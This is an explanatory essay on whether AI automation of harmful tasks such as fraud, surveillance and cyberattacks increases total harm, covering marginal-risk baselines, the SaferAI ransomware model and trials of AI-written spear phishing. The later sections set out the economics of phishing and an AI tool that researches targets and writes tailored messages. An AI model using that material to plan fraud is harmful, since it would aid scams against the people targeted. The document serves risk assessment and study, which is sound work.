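# Does automating a harmful task with AI change how much harm is done?

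## The argument that scale matters more than feasibility

Automation is the use of a machine for steps that a person would otherwise have to do or supervise. AI has widened the range of these steps, including some in harmful work, such as writing a fraudulent message, looking for a way into a company's network, finding one face in hours of video, or turning a classmate's photograph into a sexual image. People did all of these things before AI could. Security researchers, lawyers and AI developers have disagreed for years about how much automating them matters.

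Much of the disagreement concerns the feasibility and scale of a harmful act. Feasibility is whether a given kind of person, with given means, can do it. Scale is how many people do it, how often, how fast and against how many victims. Forgery is feasible both for someone who engraves one banknote a week and for someone with a printing press, but only the person with the press is likely to produce enough forgeries to concern a central bank.

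### The premises and the opposing inference

The case for worrying about scale has four steps:

1. People can already commit the harmful act with the tools they have.
2. Each act costs human time, often skilled time, and that cost has kept the act rare.
3. AI does the work for a small fraction of the cost.
4. So people commit the act more often, against more victims, and the total harm grows even though nothing new has become possible.

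In *AI and problems of scale*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2024) argued that "a change in scale can itself be a change in principle". He was responding to people who dismiss concerns about AI tools that make fake nudes by pointing to Photoshop, since the web has always had fake nudes. Their reasoning is that AI adds no risk if people could already do the same thing without it. People once told the music industry that Napster, an early file-sharing service, was the same thing as mix tapes. Revenue from recorded music then fell by more than half between 2000 and 2014. Even if file sharing explains only part of that fall, the comparison with mix tapes looks weak.

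The fact that people can do a harmful task by hand does not show that automating it adds no harm, because feasibility is a yes-or-no matter and harm is an amount. Those who draw that inference are right, however, that harm with AI should be compared with a by-hand baseline, which is the harm that would occur with people and existing tools but without the AI system in question. Marginal risk is the harm that the AI system adds to this baseline, and for some acts it may be close to zero. Experimenters can measure something narrower, uplift, which is the improvement in what a person achieves with AI over what the same kind of person achieves without it. Measured uplift and marginal risk can differ. For example, an experiment that scores only the quality of a single attempt may find no uplift from a tool that lets the same person make a thousand attempts.

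The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Privacy lawyers have long relied on something like it. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, argued that society depends on physical and technological barriers, as well as on laws, markets and norms, to regulate what people do. When a new technology removes such a barrier, the protection disappears even though the law hasn't changed. But time is only one of the constraints on a harmful act. The offender may also need a victim who believes the story, a way to collect the money, a laboratory, an audience, or the nerve to act. The bottleneck is whichever constraint would still limit the total harm if all the others were eased. If human time was never the bottleneck, an AI system that removes the need for it will change little.

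### Three statements of the argument

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) gives an early and detailed version of this argument. The report calls an AI system "efficient" if, once trained and in use, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person could, and "scalable" if extra computing power or extra copies would let it do the task many more times. A typical face recognition system is both, because running it on many camera feeds costs much less than paying analysts to watch them.

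They concluded from these properties, and from the ease with which software spreads, that existing threats would expand. More people would be able to carry out attacks, those who already could would be able to do so much more often, and some targets that were never worth the effort would become worth attacking.

Automation can make more people worth targeting by lowering the cost of each attempt. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, it pays for itself on average only if a success yields at least *c*/*p*. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt uses $200 of somebody's time and works once in twenty tries. A success must then yield $4,000 to break even, which rules out a great many people as targets. If the cost falls to $2 and the success rate stays the same, the break-even value falls to $40. But if the success rate also falls, to one in 2,000, the break-even value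 is $4,000 again.

The main example in the 2018 report was spear phishing. Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get information or money from people, and spear phishing tailors those messages using facts about the recipient. This tailoring used to take a person's time for each victim, so attackers had to choose between many crude attempts and a few good ones. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to ease that trade-off, to the point where an attacker might not even need to speak the victim's language.

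They expected AI to change people's willingness to carry out attacks, as well as the cost. Someone who stays anonymous and never has to deal with the victim may find it easier to consider an attack. Their evidence that distance matters was indirect. Military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets, frequently develop post-traumatic stress. If watching from far away distresses people that much, having a machine do the watching could remove a deterrent.

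New threats went into a separate category. Brundage and colleagues put realistic imitation of another person's voice there, because most people cannot do it. Six years later, Evans counted it as old, because faking a voice had long been possible and the change was that anybody could now do it. Both descriptions are fair. A tool that gives everyone a specialist's skill raises feasibility for each person who lacked that skill, and it raises scale for society as a whole. The first premise, that people could already do this, therefore means little unless it specifies which people.

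The authors based all of these predictions on general properties of AI and made them conditional on a lack of adequate defences. They also acknowledged other causes. Cheap hobby drones had recently made it possible for Islamic State to launch aerial attacks, and the falling price of hardware mattered there with or without AI.

By 2025 language models could do much of what had been imagined in 2018. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) restated the argument for these models. Nicholas Carlini studies attacks on machine-learning systems and wrote the essay in the week between leaving Google and starting at the AI company Anthropic. The essay is partly addressed to a younger Carlini, who went to a dinner at OpenAI in 2019 to argue that the company was being unreasonably cautious about its new language model, GPT-2. GPT-2 hurt nobody. Carlini now thinks that the younger Carlini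 was right for the wrong reason, because GPT-2 was too incompetent to do harm, and that the people at the dinner who worried about its successors had the better argument. A finding of no marginal risk applies to the model tested and may not hold for the next one.

Carlini put rough numbers on the cost premise. A human attacker needs hours or days to research one spear phishing victim, which costs hundreds of dollars, so only valuable targets are worth the effort. A model might need minutes or hours and cost a tiny fraction of that, and Carlini estimated that models had become 100 times cheaper in three years. These are a practitioner's estimates, not measurements of what criminals spend, but the gap is wide enough that the argument would hold even if they were off by a factor of several.

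On this view, replacing people with machines saves money and sometimes also removes a safeguard. Carlini wrote that efficiency "removes the human constraints that previously kept certain harms in check". Most people are not ruthless enough to cheat the elderly out of their savings, and a worker who finds a job repugnant can refuse to do it. Harmful projects that need several skills also usually need several people, any of whom may go to the police.

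The essay also raises a worry about feasibility. Carlini ordered the threats by how capable the models would have to be. Mass phishing needed little beyond the models of early 2025, and mass surveillance perhaps slightly better ones. An individual who used AI to commit a catastrophic act would need a system with more knowledge and skill than any one person has today. The first premise is therefore false for such an act, at least when a person acts alone.

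The security technologist Bruce Schneier has turned the same idea into something closer to a checklist. Schneier (2021), in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, predicted that AI would exploit weaknesses in social, economic and political systems with unprecedented speed, scale and scope. In *How AI Will Change Democracy* (2024) Schneier added sophistication, and argued that AI would change society mostly by doing things that people already do perfectly well. Software that trades shares matters because it is fast. AI-controlled social media accounts matter because there can be millions of them. Scope is closer to coverage: automatic enforcement that reaches everywhere would make some laws impossible to evade. ("Scale" here is just the number of instances, a narrower sense than the one defined above.)

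Speed, scale and scope multiply what people already do, whereas sophistication can make new things feasible, as when AI systems found strategies in the board game Go that no person could have devised. Schneier was most interested in cases where a change in degree becomes a change in kind, and lawsuits are one of the better examples. Suing somebody is expensive, so a lawsuit is a strong signal. If AI lawyers made suing free, the signal would disappear, and the courts would face orders of magnitude more cases than they can handle.

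Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, applied the four dimensions to AI agents, meaning AI models that use tools and carry out many steps towards a goal with little supervision. They argued that an agent needs to excel in only one dimension, rather than beat people at hacking in general. But they also judged that agents already rivalled elite human hackers in sophistication and sometimes surpassed them. If that is right, the four-step argument no longer fully fits hacking, because AI may be making new attacks possible as well as making existing ones easier.

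The same dimensions can show where automation will disappoint. Schneier and Sanders, in *Where AI Provides Value* (2025), recommended looking for bottlenecks in speed, scale, scope and sophistication before replacing a human process with AI. Many customer service chatbots fail this test, because companies invest in them for their scale but customers often find them an obstacle to getting help. An offender who automates a step that isn't a bottleneck should expect similarly poor results.

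### SQL Slammer and the limits of earlier automation

Computers were automating harm long before language models, so AI deserves special attention only if it has some further property. Evans traced the same kind of puzzle back to the databases of the 1960s and 1970s, which made it practical to do on a massive scale what had been possible only on a small one. Few cases match the speed of SQL Slammer, also known as Sapphire, a computer worm of 2003. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help.

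Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, reconstructed the outbreak from network traffic. It began shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, and within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines. It infected at least 75,000 in total. Slammer contained no destructive instructions, but it overloaded networks and knocked out database servers, which led to cancelled flights, cash machine failures and interference with elections. Many sites began filtering its traffic within an hour, which was fast for a human response but far too late to limit the number of infections.

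A faster worm did not necessarily infect more machines. An earlier worm, Code Red, had a doubling time of about 37 minutes and infected more than 359,000 machines in July 2001. Slammer spread roughly a hundred times faster but probably infected fewer. The number of machines with the flaw limited its total, and its own traffic soon clogged the networks it was using to spread. But speed did widen the range of targets. Software that ran on fewer than about 20,000 machines had seemed fairly safe from worms, because a random search would rarely find one of them. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of that size in under an hour. This example from 2003, which involved no AI, illustrates the 2018 report's point about new targets.

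Slammer picked addresses at random, and its copies could not vary their behavior. That uniformity helped defenders. Moore and colleagues described the worm as an ideal case for filtering, since a simple signature distinguished its traffic and legitimate users hardly needed the channel it used.

To pose as somebody's boss, by contrast, a fraudster needs someone to learn about the victim, write something plausible and respond to any replies. These tasks call for judgement about one person, which until recently only another person could supply. Older software could send one message a million times but could not tailor each message to its reader. Language models can, so they now do the part of the work that used to determine the cost per victim. Defenders presumably also lose some of the uniformity that made Slammer easy to filter, because no two messages have to look alike.

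### More of the same harm, or a new kind

The four-step argument concludes only that there will be more harm. Two American law professors, McKenna and Hartzog (2026), think in *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law* that lawmakers and judges too often consider only this kind of increase. They call it "scale is more", meaning that the same types of effect increase with the amount of an activity. In the simplest case, a thousand violations do a thousand times the harm of one, although they allow for other curves. In "scale is different", new types of effect appear beyond some amount. Vaccination is their clearest illustration. Herd immunity appears only once enough people are immune, so 80 per cent of the required coverage does not bring 80 per cent of the benefit, and no single vaccination produces a small share of it.

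They describe four ways in which scale can make a problem different:

- The affected population can change. A company with data on enough people learns patterns that it can use on others who share their characteristics, including people whose data it never collected.
- New problems can emerge. One employer with an arbitrary hiring rule does limited damage, because the next employer will be arbitrary in some other way. If they all adopt the same algorithm, it turns the same applicants away everywhere.
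- The original assumptions about costs and benefits can fail. Copying down facts from a public web page seems harmless when a person does it. Automated collection gathers and combines facts that had stayed obscure only because nobody had the time to assemble them.
- The set of workable solutions can change. A lawsuit may remedy one deception, but private suits look futile against automated misinformation.

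The third of these is close to Surden's point about barriers and bears directly on the premise that cost kept harmful acts rare. The other three go further than the four-step argument. Even if each act is familiar, the acts together may have an effect that nobody has seen before. In that case, the claim that "nothing new has become possible" holds only for the individual acts.

McKenna and Hartzog insist that "different" describes an activity's effects, not the point at which regulators stop tolerating it. Evans was less confident that the two can be separated. In Evans's view, some of the unease about databases came only from their novelty, and between the extremes lies a large grey area that has no right answer and that culture and politics will settle. The disagreement hardly matters for stolen money, since anyone can count the loss. It matters more for something like the ability to go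 unrecognised in a crowd, where the size of the harm depends partly on what people are used to.

As an activity becomes more common, each instance can also do less harm. McKenna and Hartzog point out that people have a reason to adapt to unusual behaviour once it becomes normal, which may weaken the case for regulation. Electric cars endangered pedestrians who listened for engines, so regulators required artificial engine noise. If every car had been electric from the start, people would probably never have learned to rely on the sound. People could also adapt to fraudulent messages or fake images once everyone expects them. Multiplying the harm one act does today by the number of future acts assumes that victims will not change their habits.

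## Comparing harm with and without AI

Fraud, surveillance and propaganda do very different kinds of damage, but the same four numbers determine roughly how much of it people suffer in a year:

expected harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

The actors are the people or groups who try the act. Marginal risk is this product with the AI system minus the product for the by-hand baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models cyberattacks with these four factors. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula but combines actors and attempts into one figure for annual volume.

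Automation can change any of the factors. A tool that supplies a missing skill increases the number of actors, and one that saves time lets each actor make more attempts. Tailoring attempts more closely to their victims raises the chance of success. Damage per success could rise or fall, since a machine might pick out the most valuable files on a stolen disk or might target victims who have little to lose.

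A fall in one factor can also offset a rise in another. If there are a hundred times as many attempts but the success rate is a hundredth of what it was, the number of successes stays the same. Some offsetting is likely, because people who needed a tool to get started are probably less able than those who managed without one, and offenders who already choose the most promising targets can only add less promising ones.

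The product counts each success separately, so it covers what McKenna and Hartzog call "scale is more" but not what they call "scale is different". It also estimates harm poorly when the first success does nearly all the damage. Outside theft, the damage often has no agreed price, and then counting victims may be the best comparison available.

### The break-even value

When criminals act for money, the number of attempts depends on how many targets are worth more to them than the break-even value, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) models that chance as depending on what the attacker and defender each spend. Spending more on an attempt is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success enough to justify the extra spending.

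*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) explains that many technically possible attacks are economically infeasible because attackers need to make a profit. For example, *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) notes that knowing the name of somebody's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. The cost of doing this work by hand therefore protects accounts. If software could collect the names for almost nothing, we would expect more break-ins by the same reasoning.

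How many more people are harmed depends on who the new victims are. In the invented fraud described earlier, an attempt by hand costs $200 and works 5 per cent of the time, so the fraudster must take an average of $4,000 from each victim to break even. If automation cuts the cost to $2 and the cruder attempts work 4 per cent of the time, the break-even amount falls to $50.

Suppose also that the number of people worth more than *V* to a fraudster falls in proportion to 1/*V*, up to a maximum of $1 million, and that 1,000 people are worth more than $4,000. All of these numbers are made up, but a few rich targets and a great many poor ones is a realistic pattern. If fraudsters attack everybody who is worth attacking, the results are as follows:

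| | By hand | Automated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | $200 | $2 | 100 times lower |
| Chance of success | 5% | 4% | a fifth lower |
| Break-even value | $4,000 | $50 | 80 times lower |
| People worth attacking | 1,000 | about 80,300 | about 80 times higher |
| Victims | 50 | about 3,200 | about 64 times higher |
| Average loss per victim | about $22,200 | about $500 | about 45 times lower |
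| Total money lost | about $1.1 million | about $1.6 million | about 1.4 times higher |

The number of victims rises much more than the amount of money lost. Each time the amount a person could lose doubles, about half as many people have that much to lose, so each doubling contains about the same total amount of money. There are about eight doublings between $4,000 and $1 million. Lowering the break-even value from $4,000 to $50 adds a little over six more, which makes the total money within reach 1.8 times larger, but the lower success rate reduces the resulting loss by a fifth.

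Multiplying by volume alone would give a badly wrong estimate here. In their main calculations, Anterola and colleagues let AI raise the number of attacks and, for some types of attack, the chance of success, but hold the damage per success fixed. Holding damage per success fixed in the invented fraud would give a predicted 64-fold rise in losses.

The example assumes, however, that fraudsters working by hand already reached everyone worth $4,000 or more. If they instead had time to reach only a random tenth of those people, losses by hand would be about $110,000, and automation, which reaches everybody, would raise losses about 14-fold. The estimate therefore depends largely on whether fraudsters were short of time or short of worthwhile victims. Only a shortage of time is consistent with the premise that human labour kept the act rare.

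The fraudsters must also be able to tell how much each victim is worth. Herley's earlier *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argued that putting effort into individual victims pays only if their value is visible and concentrated in a few people. The attacker's gain can also be much smaller than the victim's loss. In one of Murray and colleagues' baseline estimates, for ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), an average successful attack costs the victim about five times what the attackers collect. A fall in the break-even value could therefore cause a lot of damage while earning attackers very little.

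### Work that still needs a person

Automation rarely takes over every step. If a person must still do a share *s* of the work on each attempt, each person's output can rise by a factor of at most 1/*s*, even if machines do the rest instantly and for free. For example, if people still do a tenth of the work, output per person can rise at most tenfold. Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law.

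Automating more of the work raises this ceiling, but using faster machines does not. With 90 per cent of the work automated, output rises 9.2-fold if the machines do their share 100 times faster than a person, and 9.9-fold if they do it 1,000 times faster. Automating 95 per cent doubles the ceiling to 20-fold, and automating 99 per cent raises it to 100-fold. A claim that AI did "most of the work" in a crime, such as those made about AI-run break-ins, therefore means little without a fairly exact figure for the share left to people.

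The rule greatly changes the results for the invented fraud. If a tenth of the $200 still pays for a person's time, each attempt costs at least $20, so the break-even value at a 4 per cent success rate is at least $500. About eight times as many people become worth attacking, compared with 80 times under full automation, and the money lost rises by only about 10 per cent.

Since the ceiling applies to each person's output, total harm can rise further if more people take up the work. Offenders may also skip the human step and accept more failures. The person needed for that step may be someone other than the offender, such as a bank employee who has to approve a transfer.

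An attack made up of several steps that must all work can't be more likely to succeed than its least reliable step. Both Murray and colleagues and Anterola and colleagues calculate the overall chance of success by multiplying the chances of the steps together. Making a step certain when it already works 90 per cent of the time therefore raises the overall chance by only a ninth, whereas fixing a step that usually fails can raise it several times over. AI can also change which step is most likely to fail. SaferAI, the organisation behind the model by Murray and colleagues, gives an example in *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. In its ransomware scenario, attackers without AI fail more often at gaining higher privileges on a machine than at moving on to other machines. With the AI of late 2025, the experts' estimates reverse this order.

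### The marginal-risk framework

Numbers for all four factors are seldom available, and a good deal of writing on AI misuse never gets as far as a comparison. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a procedure for making one. They wrote it for open models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) anyone can download, but most of it applies to any AI system. The analyst should:

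1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state work differently.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without the models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical (such as spam filters) and legal.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds little, and an email filter may catch a deceptive message whether a person or a machine wrote it.
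5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, perhaps with the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The existing risk and defences together are the baseline for doing the task by hand. The procedure also covers new defences, which the harm formula leaves out even though people who lose money usually do something about it. It can also account for scale, since a defence that copes with a hundred cases may fail at ten thousand. Kapoor and colleagues gave the example of AI-generated images of child abuse, which could overwhelm the police even though they are already illegal.

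When they checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps, they found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it does not show on its own that open models increased the risk. It also does not show that open models left the risk unchanged.

They reached different conclusions in their own two trial cases. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had automated tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it to be considerable for sexual images made without consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but once somebody had adapted a model to a particular person, non-experts could produce them much more easily, and defending against them looked hard. Older tools existed in both cases, so their existence alone did not determine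 the marginal risk. For software flaws, they considered only the models of early 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.

Kapoor and colleagues also note that their framework does not include a comparison of a model's benefits with its risks, so it is not enough on its own to determine whether a developer should release the model. They add that it does not cover kinds of harm that nobody has thought of yet.

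### Which baseline

"Without AI" sounds clear enough, but AI developers do not always use that comparison. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, listed several others, including human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Three choices matter most here:

- A no-AI baseline shows what automation has done to the total.
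- A baseline of last year's AI shows what the latest improvement has added.
- A baseline of freely available models shows what one more release would add, given what people can already download.

All three baselines are legitimate, but they suit different questions. No AI is the right baseline for judging whether automating a harmful task changes how much harm is done. A company deciding whether to release a particular model has some reason to compare it with what is already available, because withholding it does little good if people can already download an equally capable one.

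Measuring only the harm that each new model adds can understate the total increase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each model makes 20 per cent more harm possible than the one before. After ten releases, the possible harm is 6.2 times the original level, but each assessment would show an increase of only 20 per cent. Freely available models can hide even larger increases. If one of them doubles the harm, later models of the same ability appear to add nothing because the doubling is already part of the baseline.

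Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they used. They warned that each model could seem to add little risk while the combined risk became unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this problem to a frog in slowly heating water. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects comparisons with every other available model, on the grounds that models without adequate safeguards are already widespread.

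Even with no change over time, one developer may add only a small amount to a large total risk. A commenter on the forum post *Marginal risk is BS* imagined three developers, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which makes the total risk 99.2 per cent. If one developer stopped, the risk would still be 96 per cent, so each could correctly claim to add only about three percentage points.

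Williams and colleagues found that at least six AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred in their safety frameworks to risk relative to competitors' models. The usual argument is that a company may relax its safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones, since the total risk would barely change. Williams and colleagues doubted this, because the total stays the same only if risk does not grow with the number of people using poorly protected models, and if two such models together are no more harmful than either alone. They also found it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

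*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises the related worry that each company might behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to. It also recommends stating added risk as an absolute amount rather than a percentage, because a 5 per cent rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in shark attack deaths.

Cybercrime does a large but poorly known amount of damage without AI. Anterola and colleagues adopted an estimate of $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. An AI system that added 2 per cent to the $500 billion would do $10 billion of damage a year, but the estimates are too uncertain for anyone to detect an increase of that size.

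The no-AI baseline also gets harder to observe over time. Once most offenders use AI, no unaffected group is left to compare them with, and figures from before AI reflect older software, older defences and different criminals. Comparing new models with last year's is much easier, which may be part of its appeal, but that is a weak reason to prefer it because it answers a different question.

### A model of nine kinds of cyberattack

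The December 2025 study by Murray and colleagues attempts a detailed comparison of harm with and without AI, using the formula. It covers nine scenarios, from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to espionage by the most capable states. For the baseline, the team estimated the four factors in each scenario without AI. They relied heavily on historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, and had an expert review each scenario, according to the companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

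Their worked baseline is for ransomware attacks on small businesses. They assumed ten criminal groups of about ten people each, 200 attempts per group per year, a 6.4 per cent chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success. That gives 128 successful attacks and about $102 million of damage a year. As a check, they scaled up the ransom income from these roughly 100 people to the roughly 3,000 who they think do this kind of work. This gave about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million in global ransom payments that the analytics company Chainalysis reported for 2024.

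To add AI, Murray and colleagues used two public tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench, with 40 tasks each. They asked for an estimate of every important factor on the assumption that attackers had an AI system able to solve tasks up to a given difficulty. A computer then drew values at random from the estimates many times over, which produced a range for the total harm in each scenario. One of the quantities they reported is volume uplift:

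volume uplift = (attempts per actor with AI × actors with AI) ÷ (attempts per actor without AI × actors without AI)

A value of 3 would mean three times as many attacks. A separate measure, "efficacy uplift", covers the chance of success, so readers can see whether AI is expected to produce more attacks or more successful ones.

Total harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios with AI systems from October 2025, which newer models have since overtaken. It rose further with a hypothetical AI system that could solve every task in both tests. With the 2025 systems, harm rose most in amateur invoice fraud. Volume uplift was highest in that scenario and in data theft by individuals or very small groups.

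The number of attempts per actor was not the largest contributor in any scenario, although it is perhaps the most obvious thing for automation to increase. The stated reasons included a greater risk of detection by the police and a lack of infrastructure for running more attacks. No single factor dominated. If these estimates are roughly right, for most of these attacks AI does more than let the same criminals do the same thing many more times.

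The estimates also showed that with AI, more ransomware groups would attack small businesses, but hardly any more would attack large ones. This fits the break-even argument that cheaper attempts mostly make less valuable targets worth attacking, although the results for attacks on infrastructure were mixed.

The strangest result is that the most capable spies were estimated to launch fewer attacks with AI than without it. All four factors and total harm fell in that scenario. The stated reasons were that current AI tools would get in the way of such skilled people and might mislead them. That's plausible for the models of 2025, but elite spies could presumably ignore a useless tool, and the stated reasons included the caveat that such actors could limit how much the tools got in their way.

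Murray and colleagues also identified a statistical cause for the fall. For quantities such as the number of attacks, they calculated the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. With invented values of 2, 10 and 90 attacks, the average is 22. If an estimator keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average drops to 10. The estimates with AI often had narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, so part of the fall is an artefact of the formula, and the result is weak evidence about what spies will do.

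### How much of the model is expert judgement

A language model produced most of the estimates for the scenarios with AI. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware against small businesses, in two rounds with a discussion in between. According to SaferAI, doing this for a single scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

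In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower, and the human experts predicted a much larger increase in total harm, in places more than ten times as large. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports the same pattern with other language models, whose estimates matched the human experts' well on probabilities but diverged on the number of actors and the attempts per actor. Those are the two inputs to volume uplift, so the simulated estimates are least reliable on the factors that the argument about scale depends on.

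The human experts also disagreed with one another about quantities, and they disagreed more when the AI was more capable. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. The simulated experts expressed less uncertainty than the human experts, but their range for annual damage in the ransomware scenario with 2025 AI still ran from about $9 million to about $1.7 billion.

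The baseline without AI rests on more data than the results with AI, but that data is still limited because criminals do not publish their failed attempts and victims can report only the attacks they notice. No one has yet tested the results with AI against real incidents, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The model's structure may affect its results as much as its inputs do. It assumes that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities, that defences never improve, and that its four factors vary independently. A commenter on SaferAI's account objected that the number of attacks should rise sharply once an attack becomes very profitable, and that defenders who are losing too much money should respond. SaferAI agreed that such effects exist and said that the biggest drawback of its models for now is probably that they are static.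 It had left out the links between factors because each one would require another estimate from the experts. Ignoring the extra attacks lowers the model's estimate of harm, ignoring the defenders' response raises it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Ratios such as volume uplift also cannot be calculated for a kind of attack that does not happen today. Murray and colleagues gave the example of amateurs with borrowed tools attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. The baseline numbers of actors and attempts are both zero, so there is nothing to divide by, and the analyst has to guess the number of attacks directly.

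## Fraud by message

Brundage and colleagues expected AI to ease the trade-off between sending many crude messages and tailoring a few. Researchers had measured both approaches before language models arrived, so there is a better baseline for message fraud done by hand than for most other crimes.

### Mass spam and the price of tailoring

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured mass spam by infiltrating part of Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent it. They changed the links in some of Storm's emails to lead to harmless copies of the advertised websites. In 26 days Storm sent almost 350 million of the altered emails for an online pharmacy, of which about 83 million reached a mail server. The emails brought 10,522 visitors to the site, and 28 of them tried to buy something, about one for every 12 million emails sent. Their attempted purchases totaled $2,731.88.

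The team also followed two campaigns that were closer to fraud than selling pills. Their emails tried to trick people into running a malicious program, which the researchers had replaced with a harmless one. Roughly one email in 180,000 to 265,000 got someone to run it. Storm already varied the wording of its emails to get past filters, but the filters still let fewer than one pharmacy email in 10,000 reach the inbox in the researchers' Gmail test accounts.

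The pharmacy campaign would have cost more than $25,000 to send at the retail price of the time, a little under $80 per million emails. That is about nine times what it brought in. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's operators were probably sending the spam on their own behalf and that their margins might be thin. The team had redirected only about 1.5 per cent of the network's output, so the whole campaign may have taken in around $7,000 a day. The researchers warned strongly against using their rates in any other setting, so the comparisons below use them only for orders of magnitude.

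In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley compared the same campaign with one that tailors each attempt. If the spammers just broke even, their 350 million attempts cost about $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who spends an hour of minimum-wage work on each person reaches 386 people. Tailoring makes each attempt more likely to succeed, but not by enough to make up for reaching about 900,000 times fewer people. In an experiment that Herley cited, generic phishing fooled 16 per cent of people and tailored phishing fooled 72 per cent, which is 4.5 times as many.

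By the same figures, each pharmacy email earned about 0.0008 cents. If tailoring multiplied sales by 4.5, it would add about 0.003 cents per email. A mass spammer would profit from tailoring only if it cost less than that, and any human work costs more.

### Trials of AI-written phishing

Language models can do the research and the writing. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested how well they did it. The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and assigned them at random to four groups. They then counted how many people in each group clicked on a link:

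| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, then checked by a person | 56% |

These percentages amount to about three people in the first group and 13 or 14 in each of the others. This difference is large enough to show that the other emails worked better than generic spam, but the trial was far too small to establish that AI and experts were equally good. The experts also wrote a single email to suit all the students and researchers in their group, whereas the AI tool wrote a different one for each person.

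The researchers did the tool's job by hand for four people, taking about 34 minutes per person to find the information and write the email. Checking and correcting the AI's work took less than three minutes, while full automation took no human time and cost about four cents per email. The tool found accurate and useful information in 88 per cent of cases and described the wrong person in 4 per cent.

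At four cents, a tailored message is far cheaper than one that takes half an hour of work, but it still costs 500 times the retail price of spam in 2008 and more than 1,000 times the price at which tailoring would have been profitable for the pharmacy spammers. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, an essay by members of the same group on Schneier on Security, therefore goes too far in concluding that full automation brings the cost of tailored phishing down to that of mass email. At four cents, tailoring is worthwhile for frauds that succeed much more often than pharmacy spam did, or that take much more from each victim.

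Heiding and colleagues also estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but the evidence for this figure is much weaker than for the click rates. They had no data on how often a click leads to a payment, so they used rates of 0.6 to 7.9 per cent from legitimate online marketing. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and acknowledged that this probably made all their profit estimates too high.

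Their model also counts half an hour of work for every recipient of the experts' email, although the experts wrote it only once. Spread over the 25 or so recipients, that is little more than a minute each. With that correction, US wages and the middle payment rate, the experts' loss of $31 an hour becomes a profit of about $52, compared with $66 for full automation. AI's advantage should be greater with a large and varied audience, because no single email would suit everyone. An attacker would need a large audience anyway to recover the cost of building the tool, which the researchers put at about $16,000. At low wages, that would take between 2,900 and 54,000 targets, depending on the payment rate.

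The trial is now mainly of historical interest because it used models from 2024. Models had already improved quickly by then. In several studies from 2023, including *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, AI needed human help to match experts. The journal version of the trial, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gives the same click rates as the original, so its later date doesn't indicate newer evidence.

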